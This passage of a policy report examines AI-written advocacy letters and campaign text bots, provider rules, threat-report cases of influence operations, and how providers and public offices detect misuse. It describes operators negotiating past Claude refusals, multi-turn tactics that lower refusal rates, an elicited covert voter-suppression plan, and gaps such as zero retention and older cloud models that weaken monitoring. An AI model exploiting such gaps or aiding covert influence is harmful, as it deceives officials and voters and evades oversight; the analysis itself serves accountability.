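If Influent ran on Claude in August 2026, Anthropic's September 2025 policy applied. Antell's invented memory closely fits that policy's clause on fabricated information in grassroots advocacy, and Anthropic's current rules on false information and hidden sponsors would cover the same conduct. If Influent used an OpenAI model, OpenAI's safest basis for action would be its rule against deceit. Its ban on lobbying is less certain to apply, because the letters asked Bonta to drop a lawsuit rather than change a law, and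 OpenAI has not defined "lobbying". Impersonation would be hard to establish under either company's policy when the signatory could read the letter and chose to send it.

Neither campaign achieved its goal. Knox County's commissioners voted in August to cancel the Flock contract. Bonta has continued his lawsuit, and in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger*, the California Attorney General's Office announced an agreement that stops the merger until June 2027 or a court ruling.

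### Text bots before the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns also used AI to hold text conversations with voters. In most cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies, according to Javaid's (2026) NPR report, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Vendors train some of these bots to sound like the candidate. A candidate who hires such a vendor has agreed to the imitation, but it may still mislead voters.

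The vendor Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that number. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, it builds a bot from the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points. Another vendor, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in 2026. It said that 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. If each person received one text and only the longer exchanges count as conversations, those percentages would give 12,500 to 50,000 conversations, a range that includes the company's reported total.

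The best-documented case comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, by using Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9 percent, replied. Taylor won easily, and nothing suggests the bot decided the result.

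The Wisconsin bot called itself "a virtual assistant" and did not pose as Taylor, so it was much less deceptive than the Dean Phillips bot, which imitated a candidate on behalf of an outside committee. Taylor's campaign said it could not control outside groups. Javaid reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Deseret News (2026) reports that there was still no federal policy in May 2026.

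The timing of the disclosure matters because a voter who replies to a campaign worker's message will naturally assume that the worker is still there after a bot takes over. Josh Justice, whose company Peerly sells conventional texting services, says campaigns should immediately tell voters when a bot is trying to persuade them. He competes with the bot vendors, but his argument is sound. Unlike an AI-written letter to an official, a text conversation also lets the campaign learn what worries the recipient and use her answers to shape later messages. Vector Political says that some people talk to its agent for hours.

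A label also doesn't show the voter who sent the bot. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who receives up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that even if an AI offered good information, she would have "no idea who's on the other side of that".

If any of these vendors used an OpenAI model, the bots would plainly break OpenAI's rules, even if the candidate consented and the bots were clearly labelled, because the rules forbid campaigns from running public chatbots or automating outreach. If they used Claude, the main obstacle before the midterms would have been Anthropic's ban on personalised campaign targeting, which arguably covered a list of undecided voters. The current policy no longer contains that ban. It would probably allow a bot that identifies itself and its sponsor, but not one that lets voters believe they are texting a person.

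Convos's co-founder, Tom Carroll, told Wisconsin Public Radio that his product differs from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which use large language models to create new content, because it relies solely on data from Defend Our Courts. But a bot limited to one client's facts could still use a language model. Carroll also promises replies within 30 seconds in any language, which would be hard to deliver without one. If that model came from OpenAI, the restriction on facts would not affect whether the ban applied.

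Text conversations also take place on private phones, so a provider is less likely to learn of these bots than of the Phillips bot, which had a public website. The vendors told Javaid that their clients are reluctant to go public about using the bots. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said some candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and that it is also unclear how the public will judge the tool.

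## What threat reports and outside tests show about enforcement

No provider has publicly announced action against CiviClick, Speak4, Influent or the text-bot vendors. Providers publish most of their information about enforcement in threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic have used these reports to expose state propagandists and several commercial firms, including a French advertising agency and a marketing company in Manila. Those firms ran fake social media accounts or fake news sites. None of the cases below involves a company that sells letters to legislators.

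### How a provider makes a threat report

Anthropic uses automated classifiers to flag likely violations and a threat intelligence team to investigate coordinated abuse, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). In its September 2026 report, the company describes nine influence operations and credits its own detection systems or investigations with finding seven of them. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI supplied the lead for a case in Kenya after noticing a repeat offender on its own platform.

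Investigators then look for connections between requests. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". One request for a comment about electricity prices is unremarkable, but fifty requests for the same comment in different people's voices are harder to explain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operator may use different AI models at different stages of the work, so the pattern may also extend beyond one company's systems.

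A provider can see an operator draft messages but not what happens to them afterwards. To find out, Anthropic relies on open-source research, press reports and data from other companies. It bans the accounts, names the organisation behind them if it can, and adds what it has learned to its detection systems. It also shares technical indicators, such as web domains and account names, with other companies.

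Both companies rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One is activity confined to a single community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider public exposure. The scale suits social media better than letters, because private emails to a dozen board members reach almost no public audience. A letter campaign would therefore rank low unless investigators could show that it had changed policy.

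The published cases usually include the operator's methods, the scale of the output and some of the evidence for who was responsible. They seldom include the requests or enough information to estimate how many similar cases exist. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, covers two "clusters" of accounts without giving the number of accounts in either. Anthropic has disclosed more about hacking. It analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The influence section of the September report has no equivalent count.

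Private warnings do not normally appear in threat reports either. OpenAI's warning to Savoy, the researcher who generated imitation presidential speeches, became public because he wrote about it.

On paper, both companies' investigations cover deceptive advocacy campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who hide their identity or intentions. Anthropic similarly refers to concealing an activity's "origin, sponsorship, or coordination". Neither definition requires a foreign government or a social media account. The third test letter, in which a vendor hides the sponsor from the official, arguably meets both.

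### Firms that sell influence

Political marketing firms have appeared in OpenAI's disclosures from the start. Michigan Public (2024) reported that when OpenAI announced its first removals of influence operations in May 2024, OpenAI and Meta had traced one of the operations to Stoic, a firm in Tel Aviv. Stoic used fake accounts posing as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens to post about the war in Gaza.

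Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reported that an "influence-as-a-service" business with several clients had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic banned the operator's accounts but did not publicly identify the firm or its clients.

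OpenAI's main case involving a marketing firm in 2025 concerned domestic politics in the Philippines. In the June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI linked a comment-spamming operation to Comm&Sense, a firm in Manila. The operators used ChatGPT to analyse political posts and produce large numbers of short comments for TikTok and Facebook, in English and in a mixture of English and Tagalog. The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos and criticised his vice-president, Sara Duterte. OpenAI banned the accounts.

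One commercial network in Anthropic's September 2026 report belonged to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Anthropic says LKM used Claude to write articles for about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted the articles. Some were genuine news stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant. LKM gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic concluded from this that the network's politics depended on who was paying, though it could not confirm who the customers were.

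Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement, and Anthropic placed the network in Category Two. Anthropic banned LKM and says it did so early, before the network could build a real audience, but its dates suggest a slower response. It traces the signs of coordination to 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, but its report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. The report does not make clear whether Anthropic noticed those articles at the time or found them later. Investigators could compare the articles because they were on public websites, but they could not have compared letters in a board member's inbox.

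BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, operated more like an advocacy vendor, selling clients access to a political platform. Anthropic linked BBS to an account that had used Claude to build the platform and aim it at Malaysia. The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, and profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Users could choose how many artificial views to give a politician's account, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. The operators also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

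Claude refused some of these requests and once identified a dossier as political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building the same capability. Anthropic removed the account and found no evidence that the content had spread to real communities. The case shows that refusals alone may not stop a persistent customer, although refused requests can help investigators recognise what the customer is building.

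In June 2026 OpenAI described accounts that it thought belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. The team posed as Americans from different backgrounds and used ChatGPT to write comments and edit images claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. It posted them on X with links to genuine news about a grid operator's power auctions. OpenAI banned the accounts and found no evidence of meaningful reach beyond the operation.

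An American consumer group could lawfully make the same argument about electricity bills, and much of the Southern California campaign also concerned household energy costs. OpenAI objected to the invented Americans and the hidden foreign client. A provider that applies the same reasoning domestically would have to object to a trade group that invents constituents, even if the group's figures on energy prices are correct.

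### A Kenyan marketer and a speech to the UN

The published case closest to domestic grassroots lobbying comes from Kenya. Anthropic reports that one operator used Claude to write posts in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many posts praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The operator had already decided what to argue and used Claude mainly to produce many posts and make them look authentic. The operator used the same process to promote retail brands.

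Anthropic could not establish who had commissioned the political posts, although they were plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. It found that the posts had not reached any real people beyond the network of fake accounts and local influencers. It put the operation in Category One but still removed the account. A small domestic operation with no apparent audience can therefore be enough for Anthropic to act and publish.

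The Kenyan posts addressed the public. Text for an official body appears only in an operation that Anthropic attributes, with high confidence, to United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials. The operator ghost-wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE. If the two speakers agreed to deliver them, the speeches resemble test letter 3, because a hidden sponsor supplied the words and willing people put their names to them. The operator also impersonated a real Swiss organisation and published reports in its name, which is closer to letter 4.

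In its summary of trends in influence operations, Anthropic says that someone delivered ghost-written testimony in a live council session, but in the case study it says it could not confirm that any of the testimony had reached its intended audience. The operation also ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, so the speeches were a small part of what made it worth investigating. A vendor that only wrote speeches for other people would leave much less evidence.

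Anthropic has also acted against impersonation of a private individual. In an operation it linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live conversations in his name. Anthropic believes his contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. It banned the accounts involved. The same rule applies to this operation and to the much simpler deception of signing a stranger's name to a letter.

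### The cases by actor, audience and aim

The table below covers the influence case in Anthropic's 2025 report, all nine in its September 2026 report and three of OpenAI's. It omits other OpenAI cases, including four on covert influence in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| Provider, year | Operation | Actor | Audience | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Service with over 100 personas | Commercial | Several countries | Public opinion |
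| OpenAI, 2025 | Political comments in the Philippines | Commercial | Domestic | Public opinion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | LKM's fake news sites | Commercial | Mostly foreign | Public opinion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | BBS's platform for Malaysia | Commercial | Foreign | Election |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Batches of posts in Kenya | Commercial marketer | Domestic | Public opinion, with an election ahead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Radio in the Central African Republic | Russian state | Foreign | Public opinion |
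| Anthropic, 2026 | Content for Russian state media | Russian state media | Foreign | Public opinion, including before Moldova's election |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Iranian state | Domestic and foreign | Public opinion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Invented news in Bangladesh | Individual partisan | Domestic | Public opinion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Exiled opposition movement | Iranians at home and abroad | Public opinion |
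| Anthropic, 2026 | UN testimony and fake influencers | UAE state | Foreign | Named officials and public opinion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Comments on American data centres | Commercial, with state clients | Foreign | Public opinion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Comments on American tariffs | Probably aligned with the Chinese state | Foreign | Public opinion |

Six of the thirteen operations were commercial, so these companies do not investigate only governments. Only three had a purely domestic audience, in the Philippines, Bangladesh and Kenya. None involved a domestic vendor of advocacy software, or letters or comments to a legislature or regulatory agency.

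### Five conversations in 250,000

Threat reports cannot show how common misuse is, because providers choose which cases to include. Anthropic published a more useful figure in October 2026, when it reported that about 0.002 percent of conversations broke its election rules. If that rate applies to the whole sample of 250,000 conversations, about five broke the rules.

A count of five is so small that chance has a large effect on the estimate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 11.7 violations, or about 0.0006 to 0.005 percent of the sample. The rate is low anywhere in that range, but it would be higher as a share of conversations about elections or voting, which made up 0.51 percent of American conversations. If both percentages are shares of the same total and all the violations occurred in election conversations, about one in 255 of those conversations broke the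 rules.

These percentages cover only Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, which an advocacy vendor's software normally bypasses. The analysis would also miss most deceptive letters about legislation, even those written in the app, because they don't concern an election. For example, it would miss a letter about the late-fee bill written in a stranger's name, even though that letter breaks Anthropic's rules on impersonation.

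Counting conversations also gives little weight to people who generate text in bulk. The Kenyan operator received 50 posts at a time. Anthropic reported that one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions in each batch. One such operator can produce more deceptive text than thousands of ordinary users while accounting for very few conversations.

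On Election Day, about 10 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That second share was about ten times as high as in the October analysis. Anthropic writes that misuse "remained rare". It reached a similar conclusion after the 2024 election, when it found that less than 1 percent of conversations on the app touched on election topics and that a small proportion of those broke its policy.

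Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has looked beyond its app. For the 2024 election cycle, Anthropic listed "auditing use cases" on its own API among its methods, along with suspending accounts in extreme cases. It also worked with Amazon and Google to detect election-related harm by customers who used Claude through their cloud services. An audit of what API customers are building could identify an advocacy vendor directly, so its results would be much more informative about letters to officials than any percentage of consumer conversations.

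### What the safeguard tests measure

Providers also test whether their models refuse prohibited requests. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful requests about elections, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 599 (99.8 percent). The legitimate requests included some for campaign content, so a model could not get a perfect score by refusing all political requests.

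The models did less well in longer simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. A 6 percent failure rate matters if an operator can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of success, twelve attempts would give an operator a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic adds further monitoring once a model is in use, so this calculation only illustrates why a high score does not guarantee security.

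Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence campaign by itself. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure the models' underlying abilities, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks. The company said such models would still need substantial human direction.

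These results are reassuring about users who reveal what they are doing, but they are less relevant to advocacy letters, because a vendor can request a letter without mentioning the deception and add a false name afterwards. The test would count the model's response to that request as correct.

Outsiders have found weaker compliance than Anthropic's tests suggest, though they used different models and methods. In August 2023, the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and another urging city dwellers in their twenties to vote for Joe Biden. ChatGPT wrote both, although OpenAI prohibited campaign materials aimed at specific demographics at the time. The Mozilla Foundation also got targeted campaign messages from ChatGPT that year. OpenAI told the Post that it was developing technical safeguards but did not want to block useful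 material, such as campaigns to prevent disease.

Those tests are now mainly of historical interest, because the models and the rules have changed several times since. But before the 2026 midterms, the Post again found that ChatGPT applied OpenAI's political rules unevenly. In October 2026, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had eventually produced an 11-page plan for a covert social media campaign to discourage Americans from voting.

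Opus 4.6 is older than the models in Anthropic's April tests, so the result does not contradict their scores, but paying users could still choose it. An anonymous source told the magazine about the weakness, and Stokel-Walker then obtained a similar result on a separate account, so the first result was not a fluke. A plan is much less than a working campaign with thousands of convincing accounts. The test is best understood as an example of the failures implied by Anthropic's own figures of 90 and 94 percent.

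All these tests measure what a model will write, but a provider can also enforce its rules by suspending a customer after the model has answered. To test that, a researcher would have to open an API account, generate thousands of letters under different names without sending them, and wait to see whether the provider intervened. Savoy accidentally ran a similar test, and OpenAI noticed. His prompts named presidents and asked for State of the Union addresses, which probably made them much easier to notice than a vendor's letters about rent.

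### Little abuse or little looking?

Cases about advocacy vendors may be lacking because vendors rarely misuse these models. CiviClick denies using AI in the Southern California campaign, and the client in the Bay Area campaign denies it too. A vendor can vary its letters with ordinary templates, and it may have enough willing supporters without inventing any. The disputed campaigns in California and North Carolina may show problems with consent that have little to do with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also named marketing firms and acted against domestic operators, so they do not seem to avoid such cases on principle.

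The other explanation is that providers have not looked very hard for this kind of misuse. OpenAI's two known actions against American political vendors, FiscalNote and the developer of Dean.Bot, both followed publicity. OneClickPolitics openly advertised using ChatGPT to vary its clients' campaign emails. Unless the company had an exception, this appears to conflict with OpenAI's ban on lobbying, yet OpenAI has not announced action against it. If OpenAI does not pursue a vendor that advertises its use of ChatGPT in this way, the absence of cases against more discreet vendors is not very informative.

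The published cases also show what kinds of deception investigators have learned to recognise. The Iranian and Chinese operators hid their locations with VPNs, BBS built tools to evade detection by social media platforms, and LKM invented journalists. An American vendor has a registered business, pays its bills under its own name and may have thousands of genuine supporters. It looks like a legitimate customer and may well be one, but investigators cannot tell from these facts whether it obtained consent for each letter or disclosed its sponsor.

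Providers can reasonably answer the charge of neglect by pointing out that threat reports cover only selected cases. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found, and that it publishes them to help other developers, governments and civil society recognise similar patterns. A routine spam case would add little. Publishing every case could also teach operators how to avoid detection, and an unproven accusation of astroturfing could ruin an honest vendor.

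This answer explains why many small cases never appear, but it would not easily explain leaving out an important one. Anthropic published the Kenyan case although the posts had reached no real audience, and OpenAI published the data centre case although the comments had attracted almost no attention. A vendor that had used AI to send a board thousands of emails under residents' names before a close vote would be at least as notable. Either company would have had good reason to publish such a case if it had found and confirmed one. It might still have preferred to deal with a paying customer in private, particularly if the customer agreed to change its product.

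Even if a provider enforces its rules seriously, vendors could still be missing from its threat reports for some time. For illustration, if twenty vendors were breaking the rules and each had a 5 percent chance of appearing in a report, the chance that none would appear would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. The absence of vendors from threat reports is therefore weak evidence that they follow the rules, unless the provider also discloses how many vendors it has examined.

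The second explanation seems more likely, but only in the sense that providers have looked mainly for fake accounts and covert state campaigns rather than for hidden sponsors and missing consent. OpenAI does monitor political text on its API, as its warning to Savoy shows. Taking Anthropic's study of 832 banned hacking accounts as a model, a provider could settle the question by publishing how many advocacy customers it has reviewed, warned and suspended, without naming them.

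## What providers and public offices can detect

A provider reviewing its advocacy vendors would start with the traffic from their software. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days in what it calls abuse monitoring logs, along with the labels its classifiers attach to them. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. It also has the vendor's account and billing details, and knows how heavily the vendor uses its models. But whether a letter is honest or forged depends on facts outside this traffic.

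| Fact | Provider | Vendor | Public office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Yes, unless the contract prevents it | Yes | No |
| Wording | The model's draft | The draft and the final letter | The final letter |
| Number of letters | Drafts requested | Letters sent | Letters received |
| Who paid | Only if a prompt mentions it | Usually the client, sometimes only a consultant | Only if the letter names the sponsor |
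| Whether the signatory agreed | No | A record of a click, if there was one | Only by asking |
| Whether anyone sent the letter | No | Yes | Yes |

The 30-day limit matters because complaints about letters tend to come late. The Los Angeles Times published its investigation of the Southern California emails eight months after the vote. If a provider's model had written the emails, the default logs would have expired by then.

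### One request, three different letters

Suppose the vendor in the late-fee campaign asks a model to write a 150-word message to a state senator in the voice of a worried landlord who rents out two flats and opposes the bill. The vendor's software sends that request four thousand times with small changes.

For test letter 2, the software adds a line naming the landlords' association and shows the draft to a supporter, who approves it. For letter 3, it leaves out the line. For letter 4, it takes a name from a list instead of asking a supporter to approve the draft. These steps happen on the vendor's computers after the model has replied, so the provider receives and returns the same text in each case.

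Some vendors' software includes a supporter's own answers in the prompt, and odd details and spelling mistakes in those answers are some evidence that a real person filled in a form. The absence of personal details doesn't show that a supporter is fake, since an honest vendor has good reason to leave out names and addresses that the model doesn't need to write the letter.

### Shared accounts, cloud resale and zero retention

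A vendor with a hundred clients may run all their campaigns through one account. OpenAI lets customers divide an account into projects, and a vendor that gave each client its own project would make a suspicious campaign easier to isolate. Otherwise the provider has to guess from the subject matter which work belongs to which client. If it suspends the whole account, a legitimate client, such as a tenants' union, loses service along with the client that invented its supporters.

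When a vendor rents a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may see nothing of how the vendor uses it. InfoQ (2026) reports that for every model on Amazon's Bedrock service before Claude Fable 5, customers' data stayed inside Amazon's systems and the developer never saw it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses classifiers to look for breaches of its own policies or the developer's. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described these checks as fully automated, with no human review.

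Anthropic has since required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, and applies its rules for them on other companies' clouds too. But in documentation on its European site, AWS says it stores the Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic itself, may review what its classifiers flag, and does not share the retained text with outside model developers. InfoQ had reported in June that the data would leave Amazon's systems, so the arrangement has either changed or differs by region. AWS's *Data retention* confirms that nothing has changed for Claude models released before Fable 5, so an advocacy vendor can avoid the new requirement by choosing an older model, which can still write a good letter about late fees.

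Some customers who deal directly with OpenAI have a zero-retention contract, under which the company deletes prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for their own users' compliance, so here the vendor has to police its clients. Automated checks still run, but according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), they have assessed each interaction separately. Such checks can miss a campaign of four thousand letters about late fees, because each letter looks harmless on its own.

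OpenAI is introducing a system called Private Safety Processing to find patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. Staff would see only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer could choose whether to share more. OpenAI gave reporters the example of a cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If an alert concerned impersonation, OpenAI would depend largely on the customer's own account of its campaign.

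Anthropic argued in August 2026 that it needed to retain data to catch attacks that "span multiple requests". *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company had begun to back away from the requirement by early September, after business customers objected. Protecting privacy makes abuse harder to detect, and Microsoft warns customers of its Azure cloud that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. Still, a vendor that asks for zero retention may have nothing to hide, since it handles the political opinions of thousands of people and may have promised to keep them private.

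### Why most alarms are false

Even a provider that can read everything has trouble finding rare violations. As an illustration, suppose a provider checks 10 million conversations and 0.002 percent of them break its rules, the rate Anthropic reported for election violations in its consumer app. Suppose also that the provider's classifier catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations.

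- Violations: 10,000,000 × 0.00002 = 200
- Violations caught: 200 × 0.9 = 180
- False alarms: 9,999,800 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are correct: 180 / 10,180 ≈ 1.8 percent

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 850 hours to check them all. Only about one alarm in 57 would be real. For half of them to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 56,000.

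A second check can help a great deal. If it kept 90 percent of the real violations and dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms, the provider would be left with 162 violations and about 100 false alarms. But a check that accurate usually needs information the first one lacked. A person who rereads a flagged letter about late fees has the same text as the classifier, and still doesn't know who paid for the letter or whether the signatory agreed to it.

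### Bulk letters are easy to spot but hard to judge

That calculation applies to single conversations hidden among millions. An advocacy vendor is much easier to spot, because one account sends thousands of similar requests that mention bills, legislators and constituents. A provider that keeps its logs could find such accounts by counting these requests, and there may be few enough accounts for a person to examine each one. OpenAI noticed Savoy's imitation presidential speeches, though there were only 740.

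The provider then has to decide whether the pattern comes from a union that names itself in every letter, a forger, a researcher generating test letters or a legislator's office drafting replies. Because OpenAI bans lobbying, it knows most of what it needs once it has ruled out the researcher and the legislator's office.

Anthropic must look beyond the traffic to find out about sponsorship and consent. It could read the vendor's website and ask to see the form that supporters fill in, the line naming the sponsor in a finished letter, and the click records for one campaign. The vendor could answer quickly if it kept good records, and would at least have to explain why if it had none.

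### Two early experiments with machine-written mail

A public office sees the letter and the signed name, but not the instructions that produced the letter. Two experiments conducted before ChatGPT's release tested whether readers could recognise machine-written text.

In October 2019 Max Weiss tested a federal website that was taking comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. His paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes how he trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states. The model generated about 179,000 new comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.

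Weiss's program submitted these comments in just over four days, and they made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments the site received. The site appeared to block his computer after 897 comments, but the rest got through. When the comment period ended, Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew them all.

He also paid online workers to sort a sample of the comments into human and machine-written, counting only the 108 who had first passed a test on obvious examples. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, no better than chance. They recognised only 31 percent of the machine-written comments, and none of them recognised one that began "As a physician and health educator". They also mistook a third of the human comments for a bot's. Some of these still contained the words "Insert Comment Here", probably left over from a campaign's template.

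These workers were not agency staff, they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, and Weiss had discarded the model's worst output. But the model was tiny by current standards, and he put the cost of the submissions at under $100.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested working legislative offices in 2020. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, generated new letters based on these examples. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between student and GPT-3 letters. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Kreps and Kriner report that reply rates for the two differed by just 2 percent overall.

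Legislators answered machine-written and human-written emails at almost identical rates on gun control and health. The machine-written emails got slightly more replies on education, though chance could explain the difference, and about 4 percent fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. At least one legislator grew suspicious of an email from "Rebecca Johnson" that described the sender as a single father.

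A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the email, since some offices may answer nearly everything. The human-written emails didn't come from real constituents either. Students wrote them for the experiment and a program sent them, so even a perfect AI-text detector would have exposed only half of the deception.

### What an AI-text detector can prove

Some agencies have considered systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report quoted by Political Wire. Detection software gives each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI text.

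The best AI-text detectors now do far better than Weiss's readers. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, all written before 2020, and on matching texts by four AI models. Pangram, a commercial product, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even in passages of under 50 words. Two other commercial products were unsuitable for texts that short, and a free detector often did no better than chance.

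Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what share of human writers it is prepared to accuse wrongly before setting a detector's threshold to match. Even a strict limit of 0.5 percent would allow 100 false accusations among 20,000 human-written letters. The Brennan Center thinks that only a highly accurate tool would be likely to satisfy the law on federal rulemaking. It notes that OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of the tool's limited accuracy.

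The research group Epoch AI tested the three commercial products again in 2026, on newer models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. All three caught nearly all the AI text from a simple prompt, but they missed 10 to 18 percent of passages where a model imitated a particular author.

The human passages were about 500 words long and came from well-known writers, while letters to officials are often shorter and less polished. Another study, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), applied a different detection method to Change.org petitions and flagged 9.4 percent of those written before the site offered an AI drafting tool. Some of those petitioners may have used AI elsewhere, so some of the flags may have been correct.

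Early results from real dockets show few fully AI-generated comments. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* covers 144 comments in two telecommunications proceedings. Pangram classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. Most came from companies and interest groups, so the result is weak evidence about mass campaigns. In a filing by the satellite company Embratel, the corporate background and early legal arguments looked human, but several later, more formulaic sections looked machine-written. A law firm might reasonably use AI this way. The institute disclosed that Claude wrote its post about the findings.

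The main weakness of detectors for this purpose is that they test whether AI wrote a letter, not whether the person named on it sent it. AI drafted all four test letters, so a perfect detector would flag the resident's letter as well as the forgery, but it would pass a form letter that a lobbyist typed himself and sent in a dead person's name.

The answer is also becoming less informative as AI writing spreads. By July 2026, more than a third of web pages published since the release of ChatGPT showed signs of AI authorship, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Legislators seem to use AI to write too. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) found a steady rise in undisclosed AI writing in the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022.

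Discarding AI-written comments would also exclude people who need help expressing their views. In *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026), participants drafted public comments with and without AI. AI made writing easier for people at every level of education and raised the comments' quality ratings, but it did not improve people's understanding of the policy.

Detectors are more useful for spotting a change across a docket than for judging a single letter. Atkinson and O'Bryan (*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, 2026) ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on more than 3,000 American and Chinese government documents, and they advise emphasising overall trends rather than confident claims about a single document. If the share of AI-written letters in a docket jumped from 5 to 80 percent in a week, an office would have good reason to contact some of the people named as senders.

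### Watermarks and the missing provider

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's choice of words so that software can recognise the text later. In one common design, the model slightly favours a secret half of its vocabulary, which changes from word to word. A 200-word letter without a watermark would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. Fewer than one in 50,000 such letters would contain 130 or more by chance.

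Unlike most detectors, a watermark could also identify which provider's model generated a text. This would help with vendors such as CiviClick and Speak4, because nobody has publicly named the models they use.

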